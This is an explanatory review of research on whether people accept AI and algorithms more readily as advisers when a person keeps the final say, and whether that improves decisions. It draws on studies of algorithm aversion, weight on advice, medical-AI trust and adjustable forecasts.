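# AI as adviser: does giving a person the final say increase reliance on AI, and does it improve decisions?

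## What does it mean for AI to advise while a person keeps the final say?

In augmented decision-making, an algorithm informs a decision that a person makes. Banks use it to grant loans, hospitals to read scans and courts to set bail. The algorithm can be anything from a points table on paper to a large AI model. It is an adviser when its output takes effect only through the person's decision. The person has the final say if they can accept, change or reject that output before it takes effect. Many organisations introduce AI on these terms, and some places legally require human oversight of certain decisions.

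Suppose a bank refuses loans to anyone whose risk of default is above 10 per cent, and software trained on its past loans puts one applicant's risk at 12 per cent. Under full delegation, he is refused automatically and the loan officer only sends the letter. With a veto, she can stop the refusal, but it goes out if she does nothing. With limited adjustment, she can change the estimate by up to, say, two points, which is enough to approve this applicant but not one at 18 per cent. The bank can also let her use the score freely, in which case she sees it at the top of the file and can follow, discount or ignore it. If the bank uses the score as a second opinion, she reads the file and writes down her own estimate before seeing the score, then decides whether to revise her estimate.

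A "human in the loop" design is any in which a person takes part in each decision, whether or not she can or does change it. An officer whose screen offers only a "confirm" button is therefore in the loop but has no say. A human fail-safe is a person whose job is to stop or correct the system when it errs. When she replaces the system's output with a different one, that is an override.

Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which people saw the AI's advice after making their own judgment. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on how well people use AI advice. In 20 of them, participants decided first and then saw the advice, while four showed the advice from the start (some papers used both). An officer with a score at the top of her file also sees the advice before she makes her own judgment, so most of these experiments don't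 match her situation.

### Two promises

People who recommend giving a person the final say claim that it has two benefits. People will be more willing to use a system they can overrule, and they will stop its bad outputs. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025), a study of forecasting aids, includes both ideas, crediting adjustable predictions with a tangible sense of control and a "perceived" ability to correct the model's errors. Feeling able to correct errors is enough for people to accept a system, but to actually correct them, people must be able to tell good outputs from bad ones.

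How much an officer likes the software and how often she overrides it do not show whether she improves on its decisions. Suppose, hypothetically, that the software recommends approval or refusal for 100 applicants and is wrong about 10 of them. An officer who likes the software accepts every recommendation and corrects none of the 10 errors. A second officer, who distrusts it, overrides 30 recommendations, including all 10 wrong ones, so she corrects every error but adds 20 of her own. A third overrides 12, eight of them correctly, which leaves two of the software's errors and adds four new ones, for a total of six. She is the only one of the three who makes fewer errors than the software.

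The officer who confirms everything may be showing automation bias, which means following a system's wrong output when one's own judgement or other evidence would have been right. *User Friendly and Adaptable Discriminative AI* (2023) lists three sources of it from earlier research: people fall back on rules of thumb, they regard the automated tool as superior, or they put in less effort because someone or something else is doing the same work. The last source is a problem for the fail-safe idea, because an officer who knows that the software has already checked the file has a reason to check it less carefully.

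The promises can also conflict. An officer who corrects the system has to notice its errors, and one of the best-known findings in this field is that people become less willing to use an algorithm after seeing it err.

### Where the reluctance comes from

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) summarises decades of research comparing formulas with human forecasters, including experts. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed 20 forecasting studies, on topics such as academic performance and parole violations, and concluded that formulas predicted better than people. In 2000 Grove and colleagues pooled 136 studies of human health and behaviour and found that formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate on average. Organisations were slow to adopt formulas. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), in which Dietvorst and colleagues tested forecasts that people could adjust,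 cites a 2003 survey of 240 firms. Many did not use algorithms for forecasting, and those that did made fewer forecasting errors.

Before the 2015 experiments, the evidence on why people hold back was largely anecdotal. In the first experiment, 361 people acted as admissions officers and used application data to predict how well real business students had done. A statistical model made predictions from the same data. First, one group saw the model's predictions for 15 students along with the true results. Another group made its own predictions and saw the results, a third saw how both it and the model did, and a fourth saw neither. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their earnings on ten further predictions, each of which paid a dollar if it fell within five percentiles of the true result.

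People who had watched the model make forecasts were less likely to choose it, although its forecasts would have earned $1.78 on average and the participants' own $1.38. Dietvorst and colleagues found the same pattern when people ranked American states by airline passengers, where participants' errors were almost twice as large as the model's, and when people chose between the model and another participant. Across the five studies, 610 of the 741 people who saw both forecasters perform saw the model do better, but even those 610 were less likely to choose it than people who had never seen it perform. This last difference was not statistically significant in the smaller airline study, but it was in a repeat with 1,036 people.

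Participants' ratings of confidence suggest a double standard. Watching the model lowered confidence in the model in all four studies that varied what people saw, while watching the human, who made larger mistakes, lowered confidence in the human in only one. Participants in the 2015 studies thought the model more likely than the human to be exactly right, which is evidence against the idea that people hope for a perfect forecast and think only a person can deliver one. But according to Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?*, later work by Dietvorst and Soaham Bharti found that people would risk a very inaccurate forecast for a chance at an almost exact one, which favours a human's erratic forecasts over a formula's consistent ones. People's reluctance to use the model is therefore better established than the reason for it, although the two results do not strictly contradict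 each other.

Participants in these experiments had to commit to either the model's forecasts or their own for all the paid rounds, and could not look at the model's number and then amend it. In the bank's terms, they were choosing whether to delegate. The experiments therefore show that people are reluctant to hand a decision to a model they have seen make mistakes. They don't show how the same people would use the model as an adviser, which is why giving people the final say is an attractive remedy. The models were also simple statistical ones, and Dietvorst and colleagues allow that a larger margin of superiority would presumably win people over.

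*A Systematic Review of Algorithm Aversion in Augmented Decision Making* (Burton, Stein and Jensen, 2020) covers 61 peer-reviewed articles published between 1950 and 2018. It sorts the proposed causes and cures of algorithm aversion into five themes: expectations and expertise, decision autonomy, incentivization, cognitive compatibility and divergent rationalities. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) describes the first two as false expectations and a lack of perceived control.

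A loan officer might disregard an algorithm's score for several reasons. She may have expected it to be nearly flawless and lost faith at the first bad loan, or she may trust her twenty years of experience more. She may dislike having no control over the result. Perhaps nobody rewards her for following the score, and others may think less of her for needing it; Dietvorst and colleagues cite evidence that people judge professionals more harshly for consulting an algorithm than for consulting a person. The score may not fit the way she reasons through a file. Her goal may also differ from the formula's, which is to minimise losses over thousands of loans, while she wants to make a sensible decision about one applicant whose future she considers too uncertain to express as odds.

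Giving a person the final say directly addresses only one of these themes, the lack of control. An officer who is free to overrule a score can still have false expectations of it and no reason to use it. Burton and colleagues stress that the themes depend on one another, so more control might ease some of the other difficulties.

The term "algorithm aversion" has come to be used loosely. Sunstein and Gaffe (2024), in *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, distinguish three uses: people prefer a human when the algorithm is better, when nobody knows which is better, or when the human is better. In the third case the preference is not a mistake. The useful sense is the narrow one, reluctance to use an algorithm that performs at least as well as the human alternative. Algorithm appreciation is the opposite tendency. In the broad sense it means openness to algorithms in general. In a narrower sense,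 which experiments can test, it means that people give more weight to the same advice when they believe it comes from an algorithm. A person can show both aversion and appreciation, since she may rely heavily on a machine's estimate and still refuse to let the machine decide.

### Whose willingness, and how to measure it

The applicant's and the public's willingness counts as well as the officer's. The applicant has to live with the decision, and the public may object to the practice altogether. In *The future of artificial intelligence at work*, Langer and Landers (2021) call the people a decision targets second parties and observers third parties. They review workplace research and conclude that people react differently to automated decisions when humans keep some control. They also warn that much of this research relies on vignettes, in which participants read short written scenarios and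 report their feelings about them.

The final say means different things to the loan officer, the applicant and an onlooker. It gives the officer power over the decision, which appeals to what Sunstein and Gaffe call the desire for agency. The applicant gains no power, and at most is assured that a person looked at his case. He usually can't tell whether the officer could have changed the result or whether she spent only eight seconds on it, and an onlooker knows even less. Evidence that applicants prefer a bank with human loan officers therefore cannot show that loan officers will use the software.

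Researchers measure people's willingness to use AI, and the results of using it, in four ways, ordered here from what people say to what the arrangement achieves. Stated acceptance is what people report in a survey, including how far they trust the system. Uptake is the share of people who choose the system, or the share of occasions on which they choose it, and is what the 2015 experiments measured. Reliance is how far a person's decision follows the system's output. Outcome is whether the decisions turn out better.

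One step does not always lead to the next. A loan officer may praise the score in a staff survey but never open it, or open it for every file but decide as she would have done anyway. Raees and Papangelis emphasise that trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour, so someone may distrust a system and still have to rely on it. Even agreement with the system is weak evidence of reliance, since the officer may have reached the same decision on her own.

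### Weight on advice

The usual way round that last difficulty is to record the person's judgement twice, before and after the advice. For numerical estimates this gives a simple measure:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If the officer first puts an applicant's risk at 10 per cent, sees a score of 20 and settles on 14, the weight is (14 − 10) / (20 − 10) = 0.4, which means she moved two fifths of the way to the score. A weight of 0 would mean she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 would mean she adopted it.

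The formula divides by zero when the advice matches the first estimate, and it is unreliable when the two are close. An officer who starts at 12, sees advice of 13 and settles on 15 gets a weight of 3. If she settles on 11 instead, the weight is −1, though either change may be little more than second thoughts. Researchers commonly replace weights above 1 with 1 and weights below 0 with 0. Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt (2015) did so in *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*, noting that values outside the range occur in fewer than 5 per cent of cases. This adjustment gives someone who moves away from the advice the same score as someone who ignores it.

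Their experiments also showed that the formula can miss some uses of advice. Students estimated the distances between European capitals and then saw advice that supposedly came from an earlier participant. The computer had actually generated it by raising or lowering the student's own estimate by 5 to 75 per cent. When the advice was closest to their own estimate, students kept that estimate about 80 per cent of the time, so the formula gave the advice a weight of zero. Yet they became more confident, because they had used the advice as confirmation. This matters when a person is supposed to catch errors, since a loan officer whose mistake happens to match the software's will become more confident in it.

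Average weights can also hide how individuals use advice, which a bank would want to know. *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise* (Himmelstein and Budescu, 2022) models advice-taking as a choice between keeping one's estimate, adopting the advice in full and settling somewhere between. A mean weight of 0.3 could come from a hundred officers who each move 30 per cent of the way towards the score, or from thirty who copy it and seventy who disregard it.

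Current studies adjust the formula in different ways. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), which compared advice from a company's AI, a personal AI and a human expert, reports a version that drops every round in which the advice and the first estimate were less than five units apart and limits the remaining ratios to between 0 and 1. It also fits a single weight to all rounds by least squares. Before any limits are applied, this weight equals an average of the separate ratios, each weighted by the square of the gap between advice and first estimate, so rounds where the two nearly match have little effect. Rebholz, Biella and Hütter (2024), in *Mixed-effects regression weights for advice taking and related phenomena*, replace the ratio with a regression that estimates how much the first judgement and the advice each influence the final one. When they reanalysed earlier data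 this way, they still found algorithm appreciation, which is some evidence that the effect does not come from the formula.

### From reliance to better decisions

No repair of this kind tells anyone whether the officer should have moved. A weight of 1 is excellent if the score was right and a disaster if it was wrong. Appropriate reliance means following the system when it is right and departing from it when it is wrong, and the cases that reveal it are those in which the person and the system at first disagree. For a yes-or-no decision with a known right answer there are four:

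| First judgement | Advice | Final decision | Kind of reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate: the person took good advice |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate: the person resisted bad advice |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance |

Two rates summarise the table: how often people who began wrong took the right advice (H), and how often people who began right gave in to wrong advice (F). *Beyond AI advice* (2026) builds them into a formula for the accuracy of the final decision. If the person alone is right with probability p and the system with probability q, then

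accuracy = pq + p(1 − q)(1 − F) + (1 − p)qH

The three terms cover the cases in which both were right, the person resisted bad advice, and the person took good advice.

Suppose the officer is right 70 per cent of the time on her own and the software is right 80 per cent of the time. If she cannot tell good advice from bad, H and F are equal, and her accuracy rises steadily from 70 per cent when she takes no advice to 80 per cent when she takes all of it. If the software is right only 60 per cent of the time, her accuracy instead falls from 70 per cent to 60 as she relies on it more. For such an officer, greater reliance helps only when the software is more accurate than she is, and her accuracy never exceeds that of the better of the two.

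Now suppose, with the 80 per cent software, that she takes good advice in 80 per cent of the cases where she began wrong and bad advice in 40 per cent of those where she began right. Her accuracy is then about 84 per cent. This is synergy, which means that the person and AI together do better than the better of the two alone. Augmentation means only that the pair does better than the person alone, and the undiscriminating officer achieved that by copying the better software. The arithmetic assumes that the officer and the software make their mistakes independently. If the same misleading files lead both into error, they will agree on the wrong answer more often, and the officer will see no disagreement that might make her reconsider.

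## Do people accept AI more readily when it only advises?

Researchers have mostly used vignettes and surveys to study whether patients and the public accept AI as an adviser. People clearly prefer an AI that advises a doctor to one that decides by itself. Findings are mixed on whether they prefer a doctor who uses AI to one who doesn't, and in several recent experiments, adding AI lowered trust.

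### An adviser or a sole decider

Bigman and Gray (2018), in *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions*, asked Americans and Canadians about machines that make life-and-death decisions in driving, parole, surgery and war. In one study, participants read that either a doctor or a computer system called HealthComp had approved a risky operation on a child facing paralysis, and that the child recovered. They rated how acceptable it was for the doctor or HealthComp to make that choice, from 1 to 5. The doctor averaged 3.43 and HealthComp 2.71, so people found the machine less acceptable even when its decision turned out well.

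In Study 7, Bigman and Gray asked 100 people who should decide on the operation: HealthComp, the doctor alone, or the doctor after a recommendation from HealthComp. Four chose the machine, 32 chose the doctor alone, and 64 chose the doctor with the machine's advice.

Bigman and Gray call this study "relatively inconclusive" and ask readers to treat it with caution. Of the 100 people, 96 wanted a human to make the decision and 68 wanted the machine involved somehow. But people gave only their first choice, so we don't know how strongly the 32 who chose the doctor alone would have objected to a doctor who consulted a computer. The advised doctor may also have been popular because that option adds a second source of information, or because it looks like a compromise between the other two, which can be enough to attract choices. The paper's statistical test compares the result with an even three-way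 split, which nobody would have expected.

In Study 9, participants could choose only the doctor or the machine, and when each had a success rate of 75 per cent, 7 per cent chose the machine. If the people in Study 7 were similar, most of the 64 per cent who picked the advised doctor would otherwise have picked the doctor alone. They would have been agreeing to add a machine to a doctor, rather than accepting a machine because it would only advise.

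Accuracy changed the choices far more. Seventy-two per cent of participants chose the machine when its success rate was 95 per cent and the doctor's was still 75 per cent. Bigman and Gray then showed other participants only one decider each and told them that doctors succeed 75 per cent of the time on average. The decider's success rate had no detectable effect on these participants' ratings. A machine with a 95 per cent success rate averaged 2.63, slightly below the 2.94 for a doctor with 75 per cent, though the gap fell just short of statistical significance. People evidently give accuracy very little weight unless they see two deciders side by side. A patient in a clinic is usually offered only one arrangement, with nothing to compare it to.

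Bigman and Gray attribute the aversion to how people perceive machines' minds. People judge minds on two dimensions, agency (the capacity to think and plan) and experience (the capacity to feel), and they rate machines low on agency and close to the bottom on experience. If this explains the aversion, people should object less to a machine that only advises, because someone with a full mind makes the decision. The evidence is mixed. Bigman and Gray described a human colonel as better able to think or better able to feel, and either change raised the acceptability of his ordering a missile strike by about half a point. When they gave HealthComp an expressive voice and had it describe its emotions, people credited it with a little more feeling but found it no more acceptable as a decider. They suspect that a machine with feelings unnerves people, which would cancel any gain.

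### Uniqueness neglect

In *Resistance to medical Artificial Intelligence*, Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019) found that people were less likely to use healthcare from an automated provider than from a human one, and would pay less for it. In their first study, 40 per cent of participants signed up for a free stress diagnosis when a human would make it and 26 per cent when a computer would, although the stated accuracy was the same (recounted in *Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education*, 2026).

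They attribute the reluctance to "uniqueness neglect", the worry that an AI will treat a patient as an average case and miss what is particular to them. Several of their results fit this explanation. The resistance was stronger among people who saw themselves as more unusual than others, and it disappeared when the researchers described the AI's care as personalised or when participants were judging care for somebody else.

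In their Study 9, the reluctance to use AI disappeared when the AI only supported a human provider's decision. This is the most direct evidence that giving a human the final say removes an objection to AI. Uniqueness neglect could explain why, since a doctor who knows the patient can correct advice that doesn't fit. People were as willing to use AI with a human in charge as to use a comparable human provider, but the result doesn't show that they preferred the combination, as twice as many people did in Bigman and Gray's three-way choice.

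Pezzo and Beckstead (2020), in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, objected that the 2019 data show people choosing the AI whenever they know it to be better. Three of the studies, on skin cancer screening, emergency triage and pacemaker surgery, asked participants to compare a human provider with a second provider, either another human or an AI, on a scale from 1 to 7 where 4 meant indifference. When the AI was more accurate than the human, participants on average preferred the AI in every comparison. In the skin cancer study, the average rating was 4.64 for a slightly more accurate AI and 5.97 for a much more accurate one. The same ratings also support the point the 2019 paper stressed, that a better AI attracted a weaker preference than an equally superior human did.

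In *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute in a compensatory decision* (2020), Longoni and colleagues replied that they had never claimed people always reject medical AI, though they acknowledged that a few of their sentences might suggest it. The decision is "compensatory", in their view, because better accuracy or a lower price can outweigh the drawback of automation. They cite a study in which people chose among providers that differed in accuracy (81, 84 or 87 per cent), in price ($20, $40 or $60) and in whether they were human. Whether the provider was human mattered most, with accuracy a close second and price a distant third. However, that ranking depends on the options offered. Accuracy varied by only six percentage points, and a wider range might well have put it first.

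### A clinician's presence against the AI's performance

Keeping a person in charge may make AI more acceptable, but a better AI may also make up for the drawback of automation. *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches by asking 3,000 American adults to imagine visiting a clinic where an AI would diagnose a rash from a photograph. Each person chose one visit from each of six pairs. The visits varied at random in the AI's performance, its training data, its official approvals and whether a clinician was present.

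| Change in the visit | Rise in the chance of choosing it (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Clinician present rather than absent | 18.4 |
| AI as good as a general practitioner rather than worse | 19.1 |
| AI as good as a specialist rather than worse than a general practitioner | 24.8 |
| AI better than a specialist rather than worse than a general practitioner | 32.5 |
| Approval by the US Food and Drug Administration | 11.1 |

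A clinician's presence therefore mattered about as much as improving a poor AI to the level of a general practitioner. Bracic and colleagues treat presence as a stand-in for oversight, but participants were not told that the clinician would check the diagnosis or could change it. Some may simply have wanted a person to talk to. The figures are also averages over all the other features, so they don't show whether people still care about the clinician once the AI outperforms a specialist.

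In *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care* (2026), telling people that a health professional would oversee an AI device multiplied the odds that they intended to use it by 1.47, compared with 1.59 for high rather than low performance and 1.73 for regulatory approval. It also made them less likely to want a second opinion. But the paper lists only expert endorsement and high performance, not oversight, as raising trust in the device's results. People may have counted on the professional to catch errors without expecting the device to make fewer. If so, their acceptance depended on oversight that the professional might not be able to provide. Bracic and colleagues themselves warn that clinicians have limited ability to oversee medical AI.

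### A doctor with AI or a doctor without it

All the visits in the rash experiment involved AI, so nobody could choose to avoid it. *Patient Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Care* (2025), a research review, describes nine studies that did offer patients a choice between care from AI, from a doctor or from both. Most patients preferred a doctor who uses AI. In one of these studies, 166 of 199 patients preferred AI-assisted screening. *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients* (2025) reports that 62 per cent of 12,652 patients felt positive about facilities that use AI to help with diagnosis. That share ranged from 46 per cent among those who said they knew nothing about AI to 80 per cent among self-described experts.

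Experiments that show each person only one description of a doctor find less acceptance of AI. Chen and Cui (2025), in *Impact of AI-Assisted Diagnosis on American Patients' Trust*, randomly assigned American adults to four groups to compare doctors who use AI with doctors who rely on human expertise alone. As *Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education* summarises the results, the 1,762 participants trusted the doctor less, and were less inclined to seek care, when the description mentioned AI assistance. Trust and willingness to seek care were highest when the doctor was described as not using AI and lowest when the doctor was described as using it "extensively".

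Rossi, Shamnath and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Patient Trust and Intention to Act in AI-Supported Clinical Decisions*, also compared AI with an older decision aid, the risk calculator. In mid-2024 they gave 1,185 American adults six medical scenarios in which the recommendation came from a doctor alone, a doctor with a risk calculator or a doctor with AI. The odds of trusting the recommendation were 1.35 times as high for the doctor alone as for the doctor with a calculator, and 0.59 times as high for the doctor with AI. The researchers had told participants that a calculator uses simple maths and can easily explain its result, whereas AI cannot always explain its predictions. That is true of many AI systems, but it gave participants a reason for distrust that they might not have thought of themselves.

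People's intentions to follow the recommendation varied much less by source than their trust did. The odds that they would follow the recommendation of a doctor using AI were 0.84 times the odds for the calculator, and the odds for a doctor alone were 0.88 times those for the calculator, so giving the doctor AI made hardly any difference. The medical problem mattered far more. The odds of accepting advice to go home from the emergency room with a low-risk heart condition were about a quarter of the odds of accepting treatment for sepsis.

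Surveys and experiments probably give different results partly because they present the options differently, as in Bigman and Gray's Study 9. People who see "doctor" and "doctor with AI" together may notice that the second option includes the first. If they read only about a doctor using AI, they have to guess what the doctor would have done without it, and may suspect that the doctor is less careful.

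Patients' trust also depends on how the doctor uses the AI. Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, asked people in Germany to imagine four visits to an eye doctor. The doctor either used no AI, used AI that highlighted features in images of the retina, or used AI that also suggested a diagnosis. The doctor always made the final diagnosis. Among the 489 participants in the first experiment, trust in the decisions averaged 5.28 out of 7 without AI, 5.37 with highlighting, and 5.00 when the AI also suggested a diagnosis. Willingness to follow the doctor's advice did not differ significantly.

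Concern about uniqueness neglect was also higher when the AI suggested a diagnosis, at 3.24 against 2.96 without AI. The doctor had the final say in every version, so this is some evidence against the idea that a human decision-maker removes that concern. However, the difference was no longer statistically significant when the researchers included people who had misremembered what the AI did. In comments that may explain the higher concern, many participants worried that a tired or hurried doctor would just pass on the AI's answer, and some wanted the doctor to record a diagnosis before seeing it.

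Schaffernak and colleagues tested that suggestion in their second experiment, with 570 people. When the doctor looked at the images and the AI's output together, suggesting a diagnosis lowered trust by 0.64 points compared with highlighting. When the doctor assessed the images first, the gap shrank to 0.18 and was no longer significant. These arrangements match the two in the bank example, where the loan officer either sees the score at the top of the file or uses it as a second opinion. She has the final say in both, but the people affected by the decision seem to trust it more when she has made up her own mind first. Most participants were women and many were students, with an average age of about 25, so older patients might react differently.

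Research on employees and job applicants also suggests that reactions depend on such details. *The future of artificial intelligence at work* lists the decision process, the system, the task and the result among the influences on people's responses to automated and AI-assisted decisions. It concludes that researchers have neglected design choices such as transparency.

### Distrust of the adviser itself

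In the medical studies, a doctor stands between the AI and the patient. People can also get advice directly from an AI and have the final say themselves. *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* (Myers and Everett, 2025) tested whether people trust such an adviser on moral questions, in four studies with 2,604 participants.

In the first, 1,008 people in the United Kingdom read dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save several. In one, a group is hiding from enemy soldiers in a cellar, and someone must decide whether to smother a crying baby to keep the soldiers from finding them. Participants gave their own view and then read advice from a human expert or an AI. The adviser either recommended the sacrifice because of its better consequences, as a utilitarian would, or rejected it because killing is wrong. Human and AI advisers gave the same justifications.

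Participants trusted the AI less than a human adviser, were less willing to trust it on other issues, and would blame someone more for following its advice. Their trust was more strongly related to whether they agreed with the advice than to whether a human or an AI gave it. But people who agreed with a human adviser expected to agree again on a different moral problem, while those who agreed with the AI were more likely to regard the agreement as a fluke.

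The AI in these studies had no power to decide, and people still distrusted it, so limiting a system to advice does not make people trust it. This is compatible with Longoni and colleagues' finding, because Myers and Everett compared an AI adviser with a human adviser and had no condition in which the AI decided. People may well prefer an AI that advises to one that decides, and prefer a human adviser to both. Moral dilemmas also lack an agreed right answer, so the AI could not gain trust through a record of success, as HealthComp did.

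### From stated acceptance to use

People's stated distrust of AI does not reliably predict how they will treat its advice. Myers and Everett describe an experiment by Krügel and colleagues (2023), who showed people advice from ChatGPT on whether to push one man off a footbridge to save others. The advice shifted participants' moral judgements equally whether they believed it came from ChatGPT or from a human adviser. The trade publication DHInsights describes an MIT study in which 300 people rated medical advice without knowing who had written it. They found the AI's answers more trustworthy than the doctors', even when the AI was wrong. Much of the reluctance in surveys may therefore be a reaction to the word "AI", which has little effect on people reading a persuasive answer and none on those who don't know its source.

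Stated acceptance can also overestimate use. Bracic and colleagues caution that choices in an online survey might not match behaviour, and that clinics rarely tell patients how well an AI performs or how it is governed. A feature that adds 18 or 32 points when it appears in a table cannot influence a patient who never hears about it. Many patients also have no alternative. If the only eye clinic nearby uses AI, a patient who gives it a low trust rating will probably go there anyway. The small differences in willingness to follow advice in the German and American studies are consistent with that.

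These studies give a reasonable indication of which arrangement people would choose when given the options, and they tend to favour a human decision-maker, but the studies are a poor guide to how people use the advice they receive. The stress-diagnosis study is a partial exception because it recorded whether people signed up, but it compared a human with a computer and did not offer a human advised by a computer. To find out whether a person's approval changes what people do, researchers have to observe real decisions, as they did in a field experiment with a bank's customers.

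## Do people use an algorithm more when they can change its answers?

People are considerably more likely to use an algorithm if they can change its answers, even slightly. The best-known evidence is in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, in which Dietvorst and colleagues tried to reduce the reluctance to use algorithms that they had documented in 2015. Their participants made the forecasts themselves, as a loan officer would, and earned more for accurate ones.

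### The test-score experiments

In the first study, 288 people in a university laboratory predicted the percentile in which each of 20 real high school students had scored on a standardised maths test. They saw nine facts about each student, the same nine used by a statistical model built from the records of thousands of students. The researchers told everyone that the model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Participants earned $5 if the forecasts used to determine their pay were off by no more than 5 percentiles on average, and a dollar less for every further 5, with nothing for an average error above 25.

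Most participants chose once, for all 20 students, whether the model's forecasts or their own would count. The researchers randomly assigned how much these participants could change the model's forecasts if they chose them. Some could not change them at all, some could move each one by up to 10 percentiles, and some could replace any 10 of the 20 with their own numbers. Another group did not have to choose. They saw the model's forecast for every student and could use it as much or as little as they liked.

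When people could not change the model's forecasts, 32 per cent chose to use it. The share was 76 per cent among people who could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles and 73 per cent among those who could replace 10 forecasts. Both of these groups also made smaller errors and earned more than the people who could not make changes. They were no better at forecasting on their own, but fewer of them relied only on their own forecasts.

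People who could change the model's forecasts often changed them less than they were allowed to. Those who could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles moved it by 4.7 on average. According to an earlier version of the paper, only 39 per cent of those who chose the model and could replace 10 of its forecasts replaced all 10.

People who could use the model freely changed its forecasts by 8.2 percentiles on average. They too did better than the group that had to choose between using the model's forecasts unchanged and not using them at all, and none had an average error above 28 percentiles. But they all saw the model's forecast before making their own, which probably anchored them to it. Their results therefore can't show how many people would choose a model if they could use it freely.

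In the second study, Dietvorst and colleagues tested how little control is enough to get more people to choose the model. They recruited 816 people online for the same task and let them change each forecast by up to 10, 5 or 2 percentiles, or not at all. Without changes, 47 per cent chose the model, compared with 71, 71 and 68 per cent with limits of 10, 5 and 2 percentiles. The differences between those last three shares were well within chance. Even a limit of 2 percentiles, small next to the model's typical error of 17.5, increased uptake almost as much as a limit of 10. People again used only part of their allowance, changing the forecasts by 5.0, 2.6 and 1.3 percentiles on average.

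Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge that fewer people might choose the algorithm if they could change its answers by at most 1 percentile, and more might if the limit were 20. Still, the result is convenient for an employer. Massey explains that people's changes usually make a good model worse, so ideally they would get just enough control to accept it (*Wharton's Cade Massey and Joseph Simmons discuss how to overcome 'algorithm aversion'*, an interview published by Knowledge at Wharton).

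### Limiting the size of changes or their number

A bank could also let its officers overrule the software completely, but only in a fixed number of cases. This is as attractive to users as a limit on the size of each change, but it can be much less accurate. The evidence is an experiment that the earlier version reports in full as its Study 2 and the published paper leaves to its supplement. (The published Studies 2 and 3 are therefore Studies 3 and 4 in the earlier version.)

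In one experiment, 1,040 people ranked American states by their number of airline passengers and could choose to use a model whose forecasts were off by 4.3 ranks on average. Forty-seven per cent chose the model when they could not change its forecasts, 75 per cent when they could move each forecast by up to 5 ranks, and 77 per cent when they could change 10 of the 20 forecasts by any amount. People who could change 10 forecasts were no more accurate than people who could change none, even though far more of them chose the model.

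One reason was that they changed the 10 forecasts they could alter by an average of 4.2 ranks, compared with 1.8 ranks among people with the 5-rank limit. Another was that the people who still declined the model were unusually inaccurate, with an average error of 9.0 ranks, compared with 7.7 among those who declined the unchangeable model. This may be a selection effect. If most careful forecasters accept a more attractive offer, careless ones will make up more of those who decline.

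### After people have seen the model's errors

In all these experiments people chose before they had seen the model make a mistake, and the 2015 studies had shown that seeing mistakes puts people off using a model. The published paper's third study therefore had two rounds of 10 forecasts, with 818 participants. In the first round, half of them had to use the model's forecasts unaltered, and the rest could adjust the forecasts, either by up to 10 percentiles or freely. Everyone then learned how far off the forecasts had been and chose whether to use their own forecasts, use the model's or adjust the model's in the second round. Adjustments in that round were limited to 10 percentiles for some people and unlimited for others.

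More than 80 per cent of every group chose to use the model in some way, and adjusting it was the most popular choice. People who could adjust the model in the first round were more satisfied with the process than those who could not. They were also more willing to give up that ability. For the second round, 30 per cent of them chose the model's unaltered forecasts, compared with 12 per cent of those who had used the unaltered model in the first.

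Being able to change the model's forecasts may have improved people's opinion of it. But people assigned to the unaltered model had made no forecasts of their own in the first round, so they hadn't found out how hard the task was. Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge that this may have contributed to these participants' preference for their own judgement.

In the second round, people who adjusted the model within the limit were off by 17.9 percentiles on average, and people who left it unaltered were off by 18.2, a difference that chance could easily explain. Those who adjusted it freely were off by 20.3, and those who used only their own forecasts were off by 24.5. People chose their own methods, so the better forecasters may have chosen the better methods. But the researchers randomly assigned people to be offered either limited or free adjustment, and those offered limited adjustment did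 better overall. In the first round, when people couldn't choose their method, the unaltered model was significantly more accurate than free adjustment, although the average bonus differed by only about one cent.

### Replications

The effect has also appeared in other tasks. In *Creative Drive and Algorithm Aversion* (Gubaydullina, Judek and colleagues, 2021), 157 German university students forecast a share price over 10 rounds. When they could not influence the forecasting algorithm, 44 per cent chose to use it, compared with 69 per cent when they could move its forecasts by up to €5, on a share that cost about €100. On average they changed the forecasts by only €2.11.

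In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, Bohlen and colleagues asked 280 people to predict hourly bike rentals from the weather and the time of day. Uptake of an algorithm rose from 51.1 to 73.9 per cent when people could change its answers. Sele and Chugunova (2024) also found higher uptake with a human in the loop.

| Forecasting task | Chose the model when they could not change it | Chose it when they could change each forecast within a limit |
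|---|---|---|
| Test scores, in a laboratory | 32% | 76% |
| Test scores, online | 47% | 68% to 71% |
| Airline passengers | 47% | 75% |
| Share prices | 44% | 69% |
| Bike rentals | 51% | 74% |

The largest rise in the table is 44 percentage points, in the first laboratory study. The other rises are between 21 and 28 points, which is probably a better guide to what an organisation could expect. Between a quarter and a third of people chose not to use the model even when they could adjust it.

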